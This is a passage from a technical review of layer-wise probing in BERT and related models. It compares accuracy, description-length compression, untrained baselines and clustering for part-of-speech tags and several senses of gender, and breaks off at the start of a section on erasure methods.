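Hewitt and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with 12 layers. The usual comparison showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. With layer 0 included, it persisted much deeper into the model, so the decline came from losing information that was already available at layer 0. Similarly, Kunz and Kuhlmann's English peak for usual tags came much later when the probe had access to layer 0. Including layer 0 made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa. Much of the late decline in part-of-speech profiles seems to be a loss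 of word identity rather than of information BERT derived from context.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds an upper limit to this kind of baseline. The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple information, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A score of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.65, but not if they are 0.55 and 1.

### Description length

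Accuracy measures only whether the probe's first choice is correct, not how confident the probe was or how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes both. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The score is the number of bits she needs, which is lower when the relation between vectors and labels is clearer.

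In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, she and Bob have no trained probe, so each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. They then both train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to send the second block, and a label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. If the first block has $m$ labels, the total is

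$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the probe, trained on all the earlier blocks, gives to the correct value of label $j$. Compression is the cost without any probe, $n \log_2 K$, divided by $L$.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, split evenly between two classes and divided into two blocks. The first 100 labels take one bit each. If the trained probe encodes the other 900 at 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 180 = 280 bits, and the compression is 1,000/280, or about 3.6. If a probe on another layer encodes those 900 at 0.1 bits each, the total is 190 bits and the compression is about 5.3.

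The layers differ less than this suggests. At 0.2 bits per label, the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of 87%, and at 0.1 bits, 93%. Both probes could have the same accuracy. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 bits per label also saves 90 bits, but it raises compression only from 1.10 to 1.22. Compression divides by the number of bits, so the same saving changes it more between layers that are already very good than between poor ones. A profile in compression therefore has a sharper peak than the same profile in bits per label.

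Compression also depends on the dataset. Suppose a probe needs one bit for each of the first 100 labels and 0.2 bits for each label after that. Its compression is 3.6 with 1,000 labels and 4.8 with 10,000, although the probe is no better. Unbalanced labels also raise compression. If 90% of the labels belong to one of two classes, a probe that ignores the vectors and has learned only this proportion needs about 0.47 bits per label, for a compression of about 2.1. So one should compare compression only between layers on the same data, or report the bits themselves.

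Voita and Titov tested the method on the ELMo layers that Hewitt and Liang had studied, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Accuracy, random tags | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Selectivity | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Kilobits, real tags | 173 | 96 | 115 |
| Kilobits, random tags | 302 | 515 | 717 |
| Compression, real tags | 29.5 | 53.1 | 44.3 |

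Different scores rank the layers differently in the same experiment. Layer 2 is best by selectivity and layer 1 by description length, while their accuracies are nearly equal. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.5% to 97.3%), and layer 2 had the higher accuracy with another (97.5% to 97.4%). Their description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The probe learned the random tags only after seeing most of the data, whereas it could learn the rules behind the real tags from a small part of it. Across ten probe designs, the real tags always had the shorter code at layer 0, but only two designs were more accurate on them than on the random tags.

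Word identity still affects description length. Layer 1 may have the shorter code partly because the word is easier to recognise there, which helps the probe learn quickly. The choice of probe also still matters, since the sender and receiver have to agree on one, but Voita and Titov found that it affects description length less than it affects accuracy.

Voita and Titov also tried a second code, the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. It ranked the layers the same way and also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates than the variational one. The online code is also easier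 to use, because it needs only an ordinary probe. Voita and Titov's block sizes roughly double each time, so all the training runs together use about as many examples as one run on the full data.

Fayyaz and colleagues used compression for their profiles of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, and researchers have since applied it to gender.

### Untrained models

Some of a probe's success may not come from what the language model learned. To check this, researchers run the same probe on a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe on its output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained layer 2. With a hidden layer in the probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher, at 97.1% compared with 97.0%.

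Even a network with random weights mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the neighbours are good evidence for the word's part-of-speech tag. A probe can learn to use this evidence although the network itself is untrained.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on a larger collection of texts:

| Part of speech in ELMo | Accuracy | Kilobits | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, trained | 91.3 | 462 | 24.5 |
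| Layer 1, random weights | 95.7 | 294 | 38.5 |
| Layer 1, trained | 97.8 | 192 | 58.8 |
| Layer 2, random weights | 95.7 | 294 | 38.5 |
| Layer 2, trained | 97.5 | 216 | 52.3 |

Random mixing accounts for 68% of the improvement from layer 0 to the trained layer 1 when measured by accuracy, 62% by bits, and only 41% by compression. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model less than half as much as the trained one. For part of speech, that is true of compression, which is a ratio, but not of bits.

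The random layers 1 and 2 have identical scores, while the trained ones differ. So a large part of the rise above layer 0 can occur without training, but the difference between the higher layers requires it. If BERT behaves similarly, its early rise comes partly from having attention at all, and training explains the later shape of the curve.

Hernandez and Andreas tested an untrained BERT whose word vectors were also random. Accuracy was considerably lower than with the trained model on all their tasks, though the difference was smaller for part of speech than for labelling grammatical relations. Their baseline is easier to beat than ELMo's because it also lacks the information in trained word vectors. A paper that reports an untrained baseline should therefore state which weights were random.

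### Probes limited to a few dimensions

Another way to restrict a probe is to limit how much of the vector it receives. Hernandez and Andreas reduce each 768-number vector to $d$ numbers, each a learned weighted sum of the originals, then train a non-linear probe on the result. They increase $d$ from 1 until the probe comes within five percentage points of the best accuracy for that layer.

For part of speech in BERT-base, this took 4 dimensions at layer 0, 5 at layer 1, 6 at layer 4, 7 at layer 8 and 10 at layer 12. By this measure, part of speech is most concentrated at the bottom of the model and spreads over more dimensions in higher layers. The random tags took between 26 and 256 dimensions, so compactness isn't a general property of these vectors.

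The probe read part of speech less accurately from the 4 dimensions at layer 0 (81%) than from the 7 at layer 8 (88%). The target is also lower at layer 0, where the vector can't distinguish "walk" the noun from "walk" the verb, so the dimensions there have less to represent. Each number comes from a single training run, so the difference between 5 and 6 dimensions may mean little, but the rise from 4 to 10 is probably real.

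The few dimensions are spread across many of the individual numbers in the vector. Hernandez and Andreas removed these numbers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and could cut the original 768 to 512 without much loss. Their step-by-step search may have missed smaller sets that work as well, but someone looking for a handful of "part-of-speech neurons" in BERT would probably not find them.

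Inside these small spaces, linear and non-linear probes scored within a percentage point of each other at all five layers. Hewitt and Liang found something similar in ELMo. Limiting a linear probe to 10 dimensions lowered its accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0% on real tags, but from 71.2% to 64.0% on random tags.

### Profiles without a trained probe

Researchers can also make a profile without training a classifier on labels, so the result can't be attributed to the classifier. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, masked each of 55,590 words in a collection of English web reviews, one at a time. They fed the vectors from every layer of BERT-base into the part of the model that normally turns last-layer vectors into word predictions. They then used an automatic tagger to check whether the predicted word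 had the same part of speech as the original.

The share of predictions with the right part of speech rose mostly in the lower layers and levelled off towards the middle and upper ones. The expected layer was 3.7 for the right part of speech and 5.2 for the right word, compared with 6.5 if gains were equal at all 12 layers. Predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word were most common at layers 5 and 6, after which BERT increasingly predicted the right word.

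The expected layer for part of speech varied widely between word classes, from 1.8 for particles (such as "to" in "to go") to about 4.0 for nouns and verbs and 6.7 for names. Context can raise it further. When "garage" was masked in "they fixed my garage doors", the predictions changed from mostly adjectives at layer 3, such as "new" and "personal", to mostly nouns at layer 12, such as "car" and "garage".

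Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that BERT's prediction step is trained only on the last layer's output. A low score at layer 3 may therefore mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form the prediction step can't use. The method avoids training a separate probe, but the prediction step it uses instead fits the last layer best.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, instead grouped word vectors by similarity, forming 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT-base. They used about 210,000 words from news text, leaving out very common words and grammatical ones such as articles. A cluster matched a part of speech if at least 90% of its words had the same tag. At layer 12, half the clusters matched one of nine broad classes, and 30% matched one of the more detailed tags.

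Few clusters in the lower layers matched a part of speech; most matches were in the middle and upper layers. At layer 0, many clusters consisted of words that shared a sequence of letters. Yet a linear probe at layer 0 gets up to 90% of tags right. Both results can be correct because a probe can use a small difference between nouns and verbs and ignore the rest of the vector, whereas clustering picks up only the largest differences. In the lower layers, a probe can read part of speech from the vectors, but other features mainly determine which vectors are close together.

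In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) used a method that needs no word labels. Li fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors of ordinary text at each layer, then measured how improbable the vectors of odd sentences were under it. Grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. In the lowest layers, the score mostly reflected how rare a word was. The method has very different weaknesses from those of probes, and its results support the view that grammatical information becomes prominent before meaning does, though they don't locate part of speech itself.

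### Choosing a measurement

These methods locate part-of-speech information at different layers because they measure different things, so the right method depends on how the result will be used.

| Question | Measurement | Result for part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer should a simple classifier read? | Accuracy of a linear probe | Middle layers of BERT |
| Where is the tag easiest to learn from few examples? | Description length, in bits | Layer 1 of ELMo's two |
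| Which layers hold what context adds to the word? | Conditional probing with layer 0 | Persists into deep layers of RoBERTa |
| How much is due to training? | The same probe on an untrained model | About a third of the accuracy gain at ELMo's layer 1 |
| Where does the tag take up the fewest dimensions? | Probe limited to $d$ dimensions | Layer 0 of BERT |
| Where does the tag shape which words are similar? | Clustering | Middle and upper layers of BERT |
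| When do BERT's own predictions get the tag right? | Masked-word prediction at each layer | Mostly in the lower layers |

The table omits selectivity because that score is better suited to choosing a probe than a layer. A linear probe is a sensible default for a general-purpose profile. Plotting its accuracy on real and random tags as two curves shows how much word-identity information changes with depth, and adding the bits per label from an online code shows differences that are hard to see when accuracy is near its ceiling. If accuracy and bits put the peak at the same layers, and it stays there with layer 0 included, the choice of score probably isn't responsible for it.

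## Gender: why studies find different peaks

Studies of part of speech label the same thing, but studies of gender often differ in what they label, as well as in the model, readout and score they use. The layers where they find gender information peaking range from the bottom of the model to the top. The clearest published peak for BERT is in the last layer, for the gender of people described in biographies.

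### People described in biographies

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used Bias in Bios, a collection of 396,347 biographies, each labelled with the person's gender, recorded as male or female, and one of 28 occupations. They trained probes to predict gender from each layer of several text encoders, including BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and Jina Embeddings, a newer model for document search. They scored the probes by compression, calculated with Voita and Titov's online code.

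In every model, compression was highest in the final layer. It reached 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. With two genders, a label costs one bit without a probe, so a compression of 23 means that the probe needs only about 0.04 bits per label. It typically gives the correct gender a probability of 97%. (The formula that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print is upside down, with the probe's bits on top. By that formula, a score of 23 would mean that using the vectors made the labels 23 times as expensive to send.)

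Compression also exaggerates the final rise. An increase from 10 to 23 would more than double the score but raise the typical probability of the correct gender only from 93% to 97%.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar are consistent only about the peak at the end of the profile. They write that BERT-base shows no compression of gender in its first layers and that BERT-large shows a lot, but also that all the models begin by reducing the gender signal. They locate gender mainly in the first and last layers in one place, but elsewhere describe it as barely compressible in the lower layers. They give the lower-layer scores only in graphs, which number the layers from 1 and so seem to leave out layer 0. The safest conclusion is that gender is easiest to extract at the top of BERT, while the shape of the curve below that remains uncertain.

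They also probed each layer of the same network with random weights. Near the final layers, the untrained network's vectors gave notably higher compression than the trained model's. An untrained network has learned nothing about nurses or plumbers, so a probe can succeed on it only by detecting which words the biography contains. Training had therefore made those words harder for the probe to use near the final layers than random mixing does.

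The paper doesn't state whether the biographies still contained pronouns and names. If they did, the probe mainly has to detect "she" or "he", and the label is referential gender. If these words were removed, the probe has to predict gender from the occupation and other details, and the label is closer to a stereotype. The low value of 0.04 bits suggests that at least some explicitly gendered words remained, because occupations and interests alone would rarely make a person's gender so certain. Anyone who relies on the result should check the code linked in the paper.

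The paper doesn't state the readout either. If it used the CLS vector, a late peak would be unsurprising, given what Batra and colleagues found for that readout. If it used an average over all tokens, which includes any pronoun from layer 0 on, a peak in the last layer would be more interesting, because it would suggest that BERT makes the pronoun more prominent in the last layers or spreads its information to other words.

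Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define gender bias at layer $\ell$ as a difference between the trained and the untrained network:

$$C_{\text{trained}}^{(\ell)} - C_{\text{random}}^{(\ell)} > \delta$$

where $C$ is compression and $\delta$ is a threshold for a meaningful difference. By this definition, a model that correctly registers that "she" refers to a woman is biased. That may be reasonable for a system that ranks job applications, which shouldn't use gender at all. But the final-layer peak is a result about gender information, and it doesn't show that stereotypes are strongest there.

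### Retraining and fine-tuning

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also tested whether common methods for reducing bias lower the final-layer peak. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, changes the gendered words in the training text. They describe it as replacing these words with neutral ones, but Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, describe it as swapping gendered pairs such as "her" and "him". Another method raises dropout, the share of a network's values that training randomly switches off. Researchers can apply either method from the start of training or to a finished model.

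The table gives the final-layer compression and converts it into bits and probabilities.

| Model | Compression | Bits per label | Typical probability of the correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original | 23.47 | 0.043 | 97.1% |
| BERT-base, more dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 | 97.2% |
| BERT-large, original | 23.08 | 0.043 | 97.0% |
| BERT-large, changed text afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 | 96.7% |
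| BERT-large, changed text from the start | 11.98 | 0.083 | 94.4% |

Training BERT-large on changed text from the start had by far the largest effect. It cut compression almost in half, but a probe can still read gender with great confidence. This is expected if the method swaps words. Swapping weakens the link between "nurse" and "she", but the model must still track which pronoun a text uses to be able to predict the next pronoun.

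The methods often did better on tests of the models' outputs. After the extra dropout, BERT-base improved on all three bias benchmarks that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used, while gender became slightly easier to read from its last layer. After further training on changed text, BERT-large rose from 58.7 to 84.6 on DiFair, where 100 is the best score, although its compression fell by only 12%. A model can evidently change how it uses gender in its predictions while its vectors still contain the information.

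Fine-tuning had a stronger effect on the vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base for five rounds to predict a person's occupation from their biography, then probed them for gender again. Compression dropped substantially, most of all in the final layers, and often fell below that of a network fine-tuned the same way from random weights. They conclude that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classifier on top rather than the encoder. This is possible, but they didn't test where the biased predictions come from. Vectors that contain the occupation must also retain some information about gender, because some occupations have far more women than others.

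The final-layer peak therefore applies to the original BERT. Further training on a task may greatly change how gender information is distributed across the layers, as Fayyaz and colleagues found for linguistic labels.

### Words that are male or female by definition

*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* uses a simpler label, the gender of a single word such as "baroness" or "barman". BERT-base processes each word without a surrounding sentence. The probes have a hidden layer of 100 units and were trained on 222 female and 222 male words, then tested on 404 female and 595 male words. One set of probes takes the CLS vector as input, and another takes the average of all token vectors, including the special tokens. Both sets did better than a classifier trained on the word pieces without BERT.

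The paper only plots these accuracies and doesn't name a peak layer. Its analysis of directions is more informative. The researchers wrote two versions of a text that differed only in 11 pairs of words, such as "queen" and "king". At each layer, they subtracted one version's word vectors from the other's and found the direction in which these differences varied most. This direction separated male from female words well at every layer. It also stayed similar to the direction at layer 0, so the researchers conclude that later layers mostly pass on gender information and add little.

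That is plausible for this label, because "baroness" refers to a woman in any context and BERT doesn't need to work out its gender from other words. The profile should therefore be nearly flat, like the one Lasri and colleagues found for the grammatical number of visible nouns, and a peak in it would mean little. In the middle layers, a second direction separated the words about as well as the first, so gender may be spread over more directions there without being easier to read.

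One of the paper's tables shows how often the probes chose "male" when they wrongly assigned a gender to neutral words, such as "guest" and "mentor". With three classes to choose from, they chose "male" in 83.7% of these cases at layer 0, 89.1% at layer 8 and 86.8% at layer 12. Their errors lean heavily towards "male" at every layer. These figures don't measure the probes' accuracy, so the 89.1% at layer 8 doesn't show that gender information peaks there.

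Klein and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict the gender of words at different stages of training their Dutch BERT. At each stage, they took words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother) from real sentences, averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, and fitted the classifier to the results. No word appeared in both the classifier's training and test sets. Accuracy started at 50%, passed 68% after two rounds of training BERT and levelled off above 92% after about 20. They used only the last layer, so the study shows when gender becomes readable during training but not which layer it peaks in. They suggest comparing layers next.

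They also tested each of the 768 numbers in the vector separately. Using only the best one, the classifier identified the gender of words with more than 77% accuracy, but it still scored above 92% without that number. Switching it off would therefore remove almost no gender information from the last layer.

### Stereotypes of occupations

For the gender associated with an occupation, the best layer-by-layer evidence comes from removing information rather than from reading it. Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, looked for a single gender direction at each layer of BERT. They collected 5,000 occurrences of 46 family words, such as "father" and "sister", from Wikipedia. For every pair of occurrences, they took the difference $d$ between the two vectors. The gender direction is the vector $q$ of length 1 that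 maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{different gender}} (q^\top d)^2 \;-\; \sum_{\text{same gender}} (q^\top d)^2$$

(leaving out two constant weights). Along this direction, words of different gender are far apart and words of the same gender are close together. To remove the direction, they subtracted it from the vector $x$ of every token before passing the result to the next layer:

$$x' = x - (x^\top q)\,q$$

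They then gave BERT-base 320 sentences with a masked first word, such as "[MASK] is a professor", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". In the original model, the more likely pronoun was typically about seven times as likely as the other. After they removed the gender direction from all layers, the ratio fell to about 1.4. For "professor", the probability of "he" went from 84% to 53%. BERT's ability to predict words in ordinary text hardly changed.

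When Liang and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, BERT's choice of pronoun changed most for edits to layers 7 to 10. They conclude that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers. Of the results discussed here, this comes closest to a claim that gender peaks in a middle layer, although layers 7 to 10 are in the upper half of the model. An edit's effect on pronoun choice also doesn't mean that a probe would predict gender best from those layers.

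It makes sense that edits to lower layers have less effect, because the occupation word stays in the sentence and later layers can use it to restore the association between "nurse" and "she". The drop in effect at layers 11 and 12 is harder to explain. Liang and colleagues calculated the directions from visible words like "father", and these directions may not match what the last layers use to predict a masked pronoun.

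They also removed the direction from single attention heads, and no head stood out. Removing more than one direction per layer didn't reduce bias further and made the model worse. This agrees with the one-direction approach of *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*.

Yifei and colleagues use a softer method. Instead of deleting a direction, they shrink many directions at once with a matrix called a conceptor, which they calculate separately for each layer from the vectors of gendered words. With their default setting, a direction in which these vectors have an average squared size of $s$ keeps a fraction

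$$\frac{1}{1+s}$$

of its length. A direction with $s = 9$ keeps a tenth, and one with $s = 0.1$ keeps 91%. They use the vectors themselves, not the differences between male and female words. The conceptor therefore shrinks everything that gendered words have in common, such as the fact that they refer to people, as well as what separates "man" from "woman".

They reason that each layer has its own form of bias and needs its own matrix. In one version, they inserted a conceptor after every layer of BERT and trained the model further. This could reduce bias more than correcting the finished vectors, but it made the model worse at predicting words. Liang and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied an earlier conceptor method to all layers, so they used it only on the last. Comparisons of such methods across layers can therefore reflect how much each edit damages the model, as well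 as how much gender information a layer has.

Stereotypes can also outweigh what the sentence states, as in the Dutch model of Klein and colleagues. They used a direction that separates male from female words at the last layer. When a woman had a stereotypically male occupation with an unmarked title, as in "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director"), the occupation fell on the female side only 9% of the time. With a feminine title such as "directrice", it did so 83% of the time. The direction thus reflects the word's ending far more than the subject's gender. A probe trained on the occupations might still find the subject's gender along another direction.

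Even neighbouring layers can affect a later task differently. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* trained small networks to predict the strength of an emotion in tweets from a layer's CLS vector, then tested them on pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the person. For joy, the network that used layer 12 gave the male version a higher score in 291 of 385 pairs, while the network that used layer 11 gave the female version a higher score in 310. Most of the gender information in layer 12 presumably comes from layer 11, so the reversal probably has more to do with how each network uses that information than with how much of it each layer contains. Another training run might also change the result.

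### The gender of the writer

A text can also contain clues about its writer. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, pick up these clues. The texts were product reviews, posts on Reddit and a fitness site, and Facebook posts by members of Congress and other public figures. The probes had two layers and took as input the average of the token vectors, excluding special tokens.

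This label is much harder to predict than the gender of someone in a biography. The probe on the last layer of RoBERTa-large reached an F1 score (which balances false alarms against missed cases) of 80.7 out of 100 for public figures but only 57.3 for members of Congress. Politicians may write in a more uniform style, or their staff may write for them.

The higher layers tended to give better scores, but the differences between layers were small compared with the variation across five runs. In DeBERTa v3 base, a later version trained to detect replaced words, the lower layers were often better. Lauscher and colleagues also probed for grammatical acceptability, and that score rose much more clearly with depth. They conclude that information about writers is far less localized. Because the curves are so noisy, a single peak layer for the writer's gender would mean little.

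Their other experiments suggest why the pattern might differ from the one for grammar. Models kept encoding more information about writers as the training text grew from 1 million to 30 billion words, while grammar scores levelled off sooner. Clues about the writer are probably faint and spread over many words, so a model may not extract them at any single step. Further training on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging or sentiment analysis didn't increase this information, and sometimes reduced it in the last 5 to 10 layers of RoBERTa-large. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar likewise found that fine-tuning mainly affects the gender information in the last layers.

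### Names in a request to Llama

A recent study outside the BERT family shows how much the position and length of a text can matter. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer text generator, requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. Each request ended with an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The researchers averaged the token vectors at each layer and trained linear probes to predict the name's gender.

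Accuracy peaked at only 71.7%, at layer 5, and mostly stayed between 61% and 68% in later layers. Each request had two versions, one with features that research associates with women's language, such as "maybe" and "we", and one with features associated with men's. Probes on the same vectors could tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5 and at least 96% at every layer from 1 to 28.

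Van Koevering and Field suggest that the name occupies a smaller part of the vector and that the model uses it less. Consistent with this, the name had almost no effect on the model's answers, whereas the style changed how formal and complex they were. But averaging over the tokens could by itself explain much of the gap between the two probes, because a name is only one or two tokens in a long average, while the style affects words throughout the request. Llama's attention also covers only earlier tokens, so the vectors of the words before the name can't contain information about it. A probe on the name's own vector would probably score much higher.

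The results for layer 0 also look odd because all the probes scored about 50%, even though an average of input embeddings includes both the name and words like "maybe". A possible cause is the usual penalty on large weights, which would limit the probes' accuracy if the vectors at layer 0 are much shorter than those at higher layers. In that case, the jump to 96.2% for style at layer 1 would reflect the scale of the vectors more than what the first layer does.

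Layer 5 is only slightly better than the other layers for style, so the two curves' shared peak there is weak evidence that the model handles names and style in the same place.

### Grammatical gender

Ács and colleagues found that in multilingual BERT, the result for grammatical gender depends heavily on which piece of the word the probe reads. The same model can therefore appear to compute gender in either the lower or the middle layers.

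Grammatical gender is closer to part of speech than to the other kinds of gender, because it governs the form of neighbouring words. Its layer profile therefore isn't evidence of where BERT represents women and men. The last-layer peak for English biographies also can't tell us where BERT represents grammatical gender, since it was measured with a different label, longer texts and probably a different readout.

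### Gender compared with part of speech

None of the studies discussed here used the same probe to read both a person's gender and part of speech from every layer of the same model. The conclusion that part of speech peaks in the middle of BERT and gender at the end would therefore rest on combining results from different studies, not on a direct comparison. Lauscher and colleagues used a similar design, but they compared gender with grammatical acceptability and didn't use BERT. Ács and colleagues tested both part of speech and gender in multilingual BERT, but they tested grammatical gender, not a person's gender.

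Liu and colleagues tested part of speech on single words from a treebank and reported the accuracy of a linear probe, while Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested gender by predicting one label for a whole biography and reported compression. The choice of score alone can move a part-of-speech peak, as when scoring by selectivity moves it from the middle layers to the last. The gap between the gender and part-of-speech peaks could therefore have several causes.

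Comparing the size of the scores is no better. Voita and Titov report a compression of 53.1 for part of speech at layer 1 of ELMo, more than twice the 23.47 for gender in BERT-base. But without a probe, choosing among about 45 tags takes 5.5 bits, while choosing between two genders takes only one. After compression, a tag takes about 0.10 bits and a gender label about 0.04. Part of speech therefore looks easier to extract than gender when measured by compression, but harder when measured by bits per label.

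A fair comparison would use the same sentences and the same readout for gender and part of speech. For example, a researcher could take nouns that refer to people from a treebank, add words of other classes for the part-of-speech task, and read each word's own vector at all 13 layers of BERT-base. Gender would need at least two sets of labels, one for words like "mother" and one for words like "plumber", where only a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence reveals the person's gender. In the first set, gender would probably be about equally readable at every layer. In the second, it can't be readable at layer 0 if each occupation appears equally often with both genders, so the results would show which layers bring in the context.

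The probes should also be trained on the same number of examples, because a probe with more examples usually scores higher. Treebanks contain far more words in total than nouns that refer to people.

### What the study designs can explain

The table lists what each study measured and where its result was strongest. "Strongest" means the highest probe score, except for Liang and colleagues, who measured the effect of an edit.

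| Study | Sense of gender | Model | Readout | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | Person in a biography | BERT-base and BERT-large | Not stated | Last layer |
| *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* | Meaning of single words | BERT-base | CLS or average | No peak named; one direction works well at every layer |
| Klafka and Ettinger | Subject of the sentence | BERT-base | One word | Only the last two layers tested |
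| Klein and colleagues | Meaning of words and stereotypes | Dutch BERT | Average of a word's pieces | Only the last layer tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Stereotypes of occupations | BERT-base | BERT's prediction of a masked pronoun | Layers 7 to 10 |
| Lauscher and colleagues | Writer of the text | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Average without special tokens | Mostly higher layers, with large variation |
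| Van Koevering and Field | Name at the end of a request | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average | Layer 5 of 28 |
| Ács and colleagues | Grammatical gender | Multilingual BERT | First or last piece | Depends on the piece |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Words like "baroness" carry their gender at every layer, while the gender of a plumber called "she" has to come from context. Liang and colleagues' edits show where a change affects the model's choice of pronoun, which can easily be a few layers below the layer where gender is easiest to read. The low score for names in Llama likely results from averaging over a long request.

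The studies' designs don't explain why gender is harder to read from trained BERT than from an untrained network shortly before the last layer, but easiest to read in the last layer itself. The last layer prepares BERT's word predictions, including those for pronouns, which might make the difference between "he" and "she" more prominent there. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that word identity in general is hardest to read at BERT's last layer, so pronouns would have to be an exception. Probing the biographies with the pronouns removed, using both the CLS vector and the average, would show whether the peak depends on the pronouns.

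The effect of model size is also unclear. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that larger models store more gender information, but in the last layer BERT-base scores slightly higher than BERT-large. They attribute the lower compression in RoBERTa-base to its architecture, although RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT and differs mainly in its training. In DeBERTa v3 base, the lower layers are often better for predicting the writer's gender, while in related models the higher layers usually are, and there is no good explanation for this difference. DeBERTa's training task is a possible cause, but ELECTRA has a similar task, and its best layers for linguistic labels were deeper in the model than BERT's.

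## Testing whether the model uses the information at the peak

Because each layer adds to a word's vector instead of replacing it, BERT can carry a label through many layers without using it.

Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT-base uses grammatical number when choosing a verb. They could read whether a visible noun was singular or plural from every layer. They then erased this information from the subject noun and had BERT choose between "goes" and "go" for a masked verb. BERT's choices got worse only when they erased it at layer 8 or below. In the higher layers, the noun's number was just as readable, but the choice of verb no longer depended on it.

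### The test step by step

To find out whether a model uses a label, researchers erase it and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. For one layer of BERT, it works as follows:

1. Pick a prediction that should depend on the label, such as a missing word or the form of a verb.
2. Run labelled training text through the model, store the word vectors at the chosen layer, and use them to fit an eraser, a function that removes the label from a vector.
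3. Check on held-out text that a newly trained probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the test text up to the chosen layer, apply the eraser to the vectors, and let the remaining layers continue from the result.
5. Measure how much the model's predictions change.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with an eraser that removes the same number of random directions.

Step 6 is necessary because almost any change to a vector can make the predictions worse. If the random eraser worsens them as much as the real one, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the label.

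Elazar and colleagues measured the change in two ways. One is accuracy, the share of words that BERT predicts correctly. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between BERT's probabilities for each word $w$ before erasure, $p(w)$, and after it, $q(w)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero if nothing changes, and it also registers changes that leave the top prediction the same.

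In a further check, they gave the correct label back as a separate vector of 32 numbers and retrained only the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. The check somewhat favors this explanation, because BERT predicts words 3 to 4 points better with the extra labels and training even when nothing has been erased.

### Repeated linear projection

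Elazar and colleagues erased labels with iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had published earlier in 2020. It starts with an ordinary linear probe. For a label with two values, the probe has one weight vector $\theta$ and bases its decision on the product $\theta^\top x$. The eraser removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\theta$. This is the projection that Liang and colleagues used for their gender direction, written for a vector of any length:

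$$x' = x - \frac{\theta^\top x}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

For example, if $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $\theta^\top x = 10$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 25$, so $x' = (2, 1) - 0.4\,(3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Now $\theta^\top x' = 0$, and the same holds for every other vector after projection, so this probe can no longer tell the vectors apart.

A new probe can usually find the label along another direction, so the researcher trains one on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe's accuracy came within one point of guessing. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. For 12 broad part-of-speech tags at BERT's last layer, they needed 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from the 768-dimensional vectors.

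### Mean projection and LEACE

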